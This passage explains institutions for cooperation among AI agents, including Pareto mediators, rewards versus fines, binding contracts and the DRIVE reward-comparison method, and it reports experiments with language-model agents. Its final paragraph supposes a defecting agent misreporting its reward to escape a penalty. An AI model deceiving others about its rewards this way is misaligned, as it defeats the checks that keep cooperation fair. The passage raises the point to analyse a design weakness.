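The Pareto Mediator also has a weakness that does not appear in two-player games. In the four-player token game, suppose everybody intends to contribute nothing and three players delegate. The mediator has all three contribute everything, which raises their earnings from 20 to 24. The fourth player earns 44 by staying out and would earn only 32 by joining, so it has no reason to delegate. The mediator could change that by threatening to stop the contributions unless everybody joins, because the outsider would then earn only 20. A designer may need some penalty for staying out, but a mild one that starts after most agents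 have joined would discourage fewer agents from joining.

Tewolde and colleagues have since tested mediators with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents proposed mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows average earnings across four games, scaled so that 0 is what each agent earns if all defect and 1 is what each earns if all cooperate.

| Arrangement | Average earnings |
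|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with their recent moves visible | 0.32 |
| The same, with their partners' histories too | 0.23 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract with binding payments | 0.80 |

All of these except the first can in theory support full cooperation, though changing partners may require the fuller histories. The large differences suggest that designers should test an institution on the agents that will use it rather than rely on a proof that a good equilibrium exists.

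### Paying for cooperation instead

Carrying out a penalty destroys value. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) compares punishment with reward in a mathematical model. If an agent gives up 1 to take 3 from another, the pair loses 4, but if it gives up 1 to provide something worth 3, the pair gains 2. A payment of money leaves the pair's total unchanged, since one agent gains what the other loses.

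Rewards have other advantages for AI agents. They don't require an agent to fear anything, and an agent has no reason to change its identity to escape a reward. A mistaken reward wastes money but doesn't remove an innocent agent from its work.

But rewards have the same second-order free-riding problem as fines. In the token game, a player gains 12 by keeping its tokens. If each of the other three promised it slightly more than 4 for contributing everything, it would do better to contribute. When all four make and keep this promise, the payments cancel out and each earns 32. However, a player that contributes but doesn't pay the others earns more than 44, so paying is itself a social dilemma.

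Binding contracts make payments automatic, which may be one reason they did best in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment. Those contracts could charge agents for defecting as well as reward them for cooperating, so the result supports enforceable payments in general more than rewards in particular. Contracts also need somebody to enforce them, and the rewards continue for as long as agents cooperate.

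Another weakness of fixed payments and fixed fines is that they may become far too small if the stakes of a game grow, say, tenfold. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DRIVE, a method in which agents compare their rewards and adjust them by the difference.

In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. If the victim has been exploited throughout, its reply is −3 − 0 = −3. This lowers the defector's reward by 3 and raises the victim's by 3, so the defector ends up with −3, which is worse than the −1 from mutual cooperation, and the victim with 0.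 The adjustment scales with the payoffs, so making every payoff ten times larger would make the adjustment ten times larger too.

Altmann and colleagues proved that DRIVE aligns the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma, but not that learners will always reach cooperation. In experiments that changed the rewards during training, DRIVE kept agents cooperating, while earlier methods, including inequity aversion and LIO's learned rewards, did not. DRIVE rewards the victim and penalizes the defector, in this example without reducing the total reward. However, it relies on agents reporting their rewards honestly. A defector that reported −3 instead of 0 would escape the penalty entirely, so among agents with different owners the method would need a way to check the reports.
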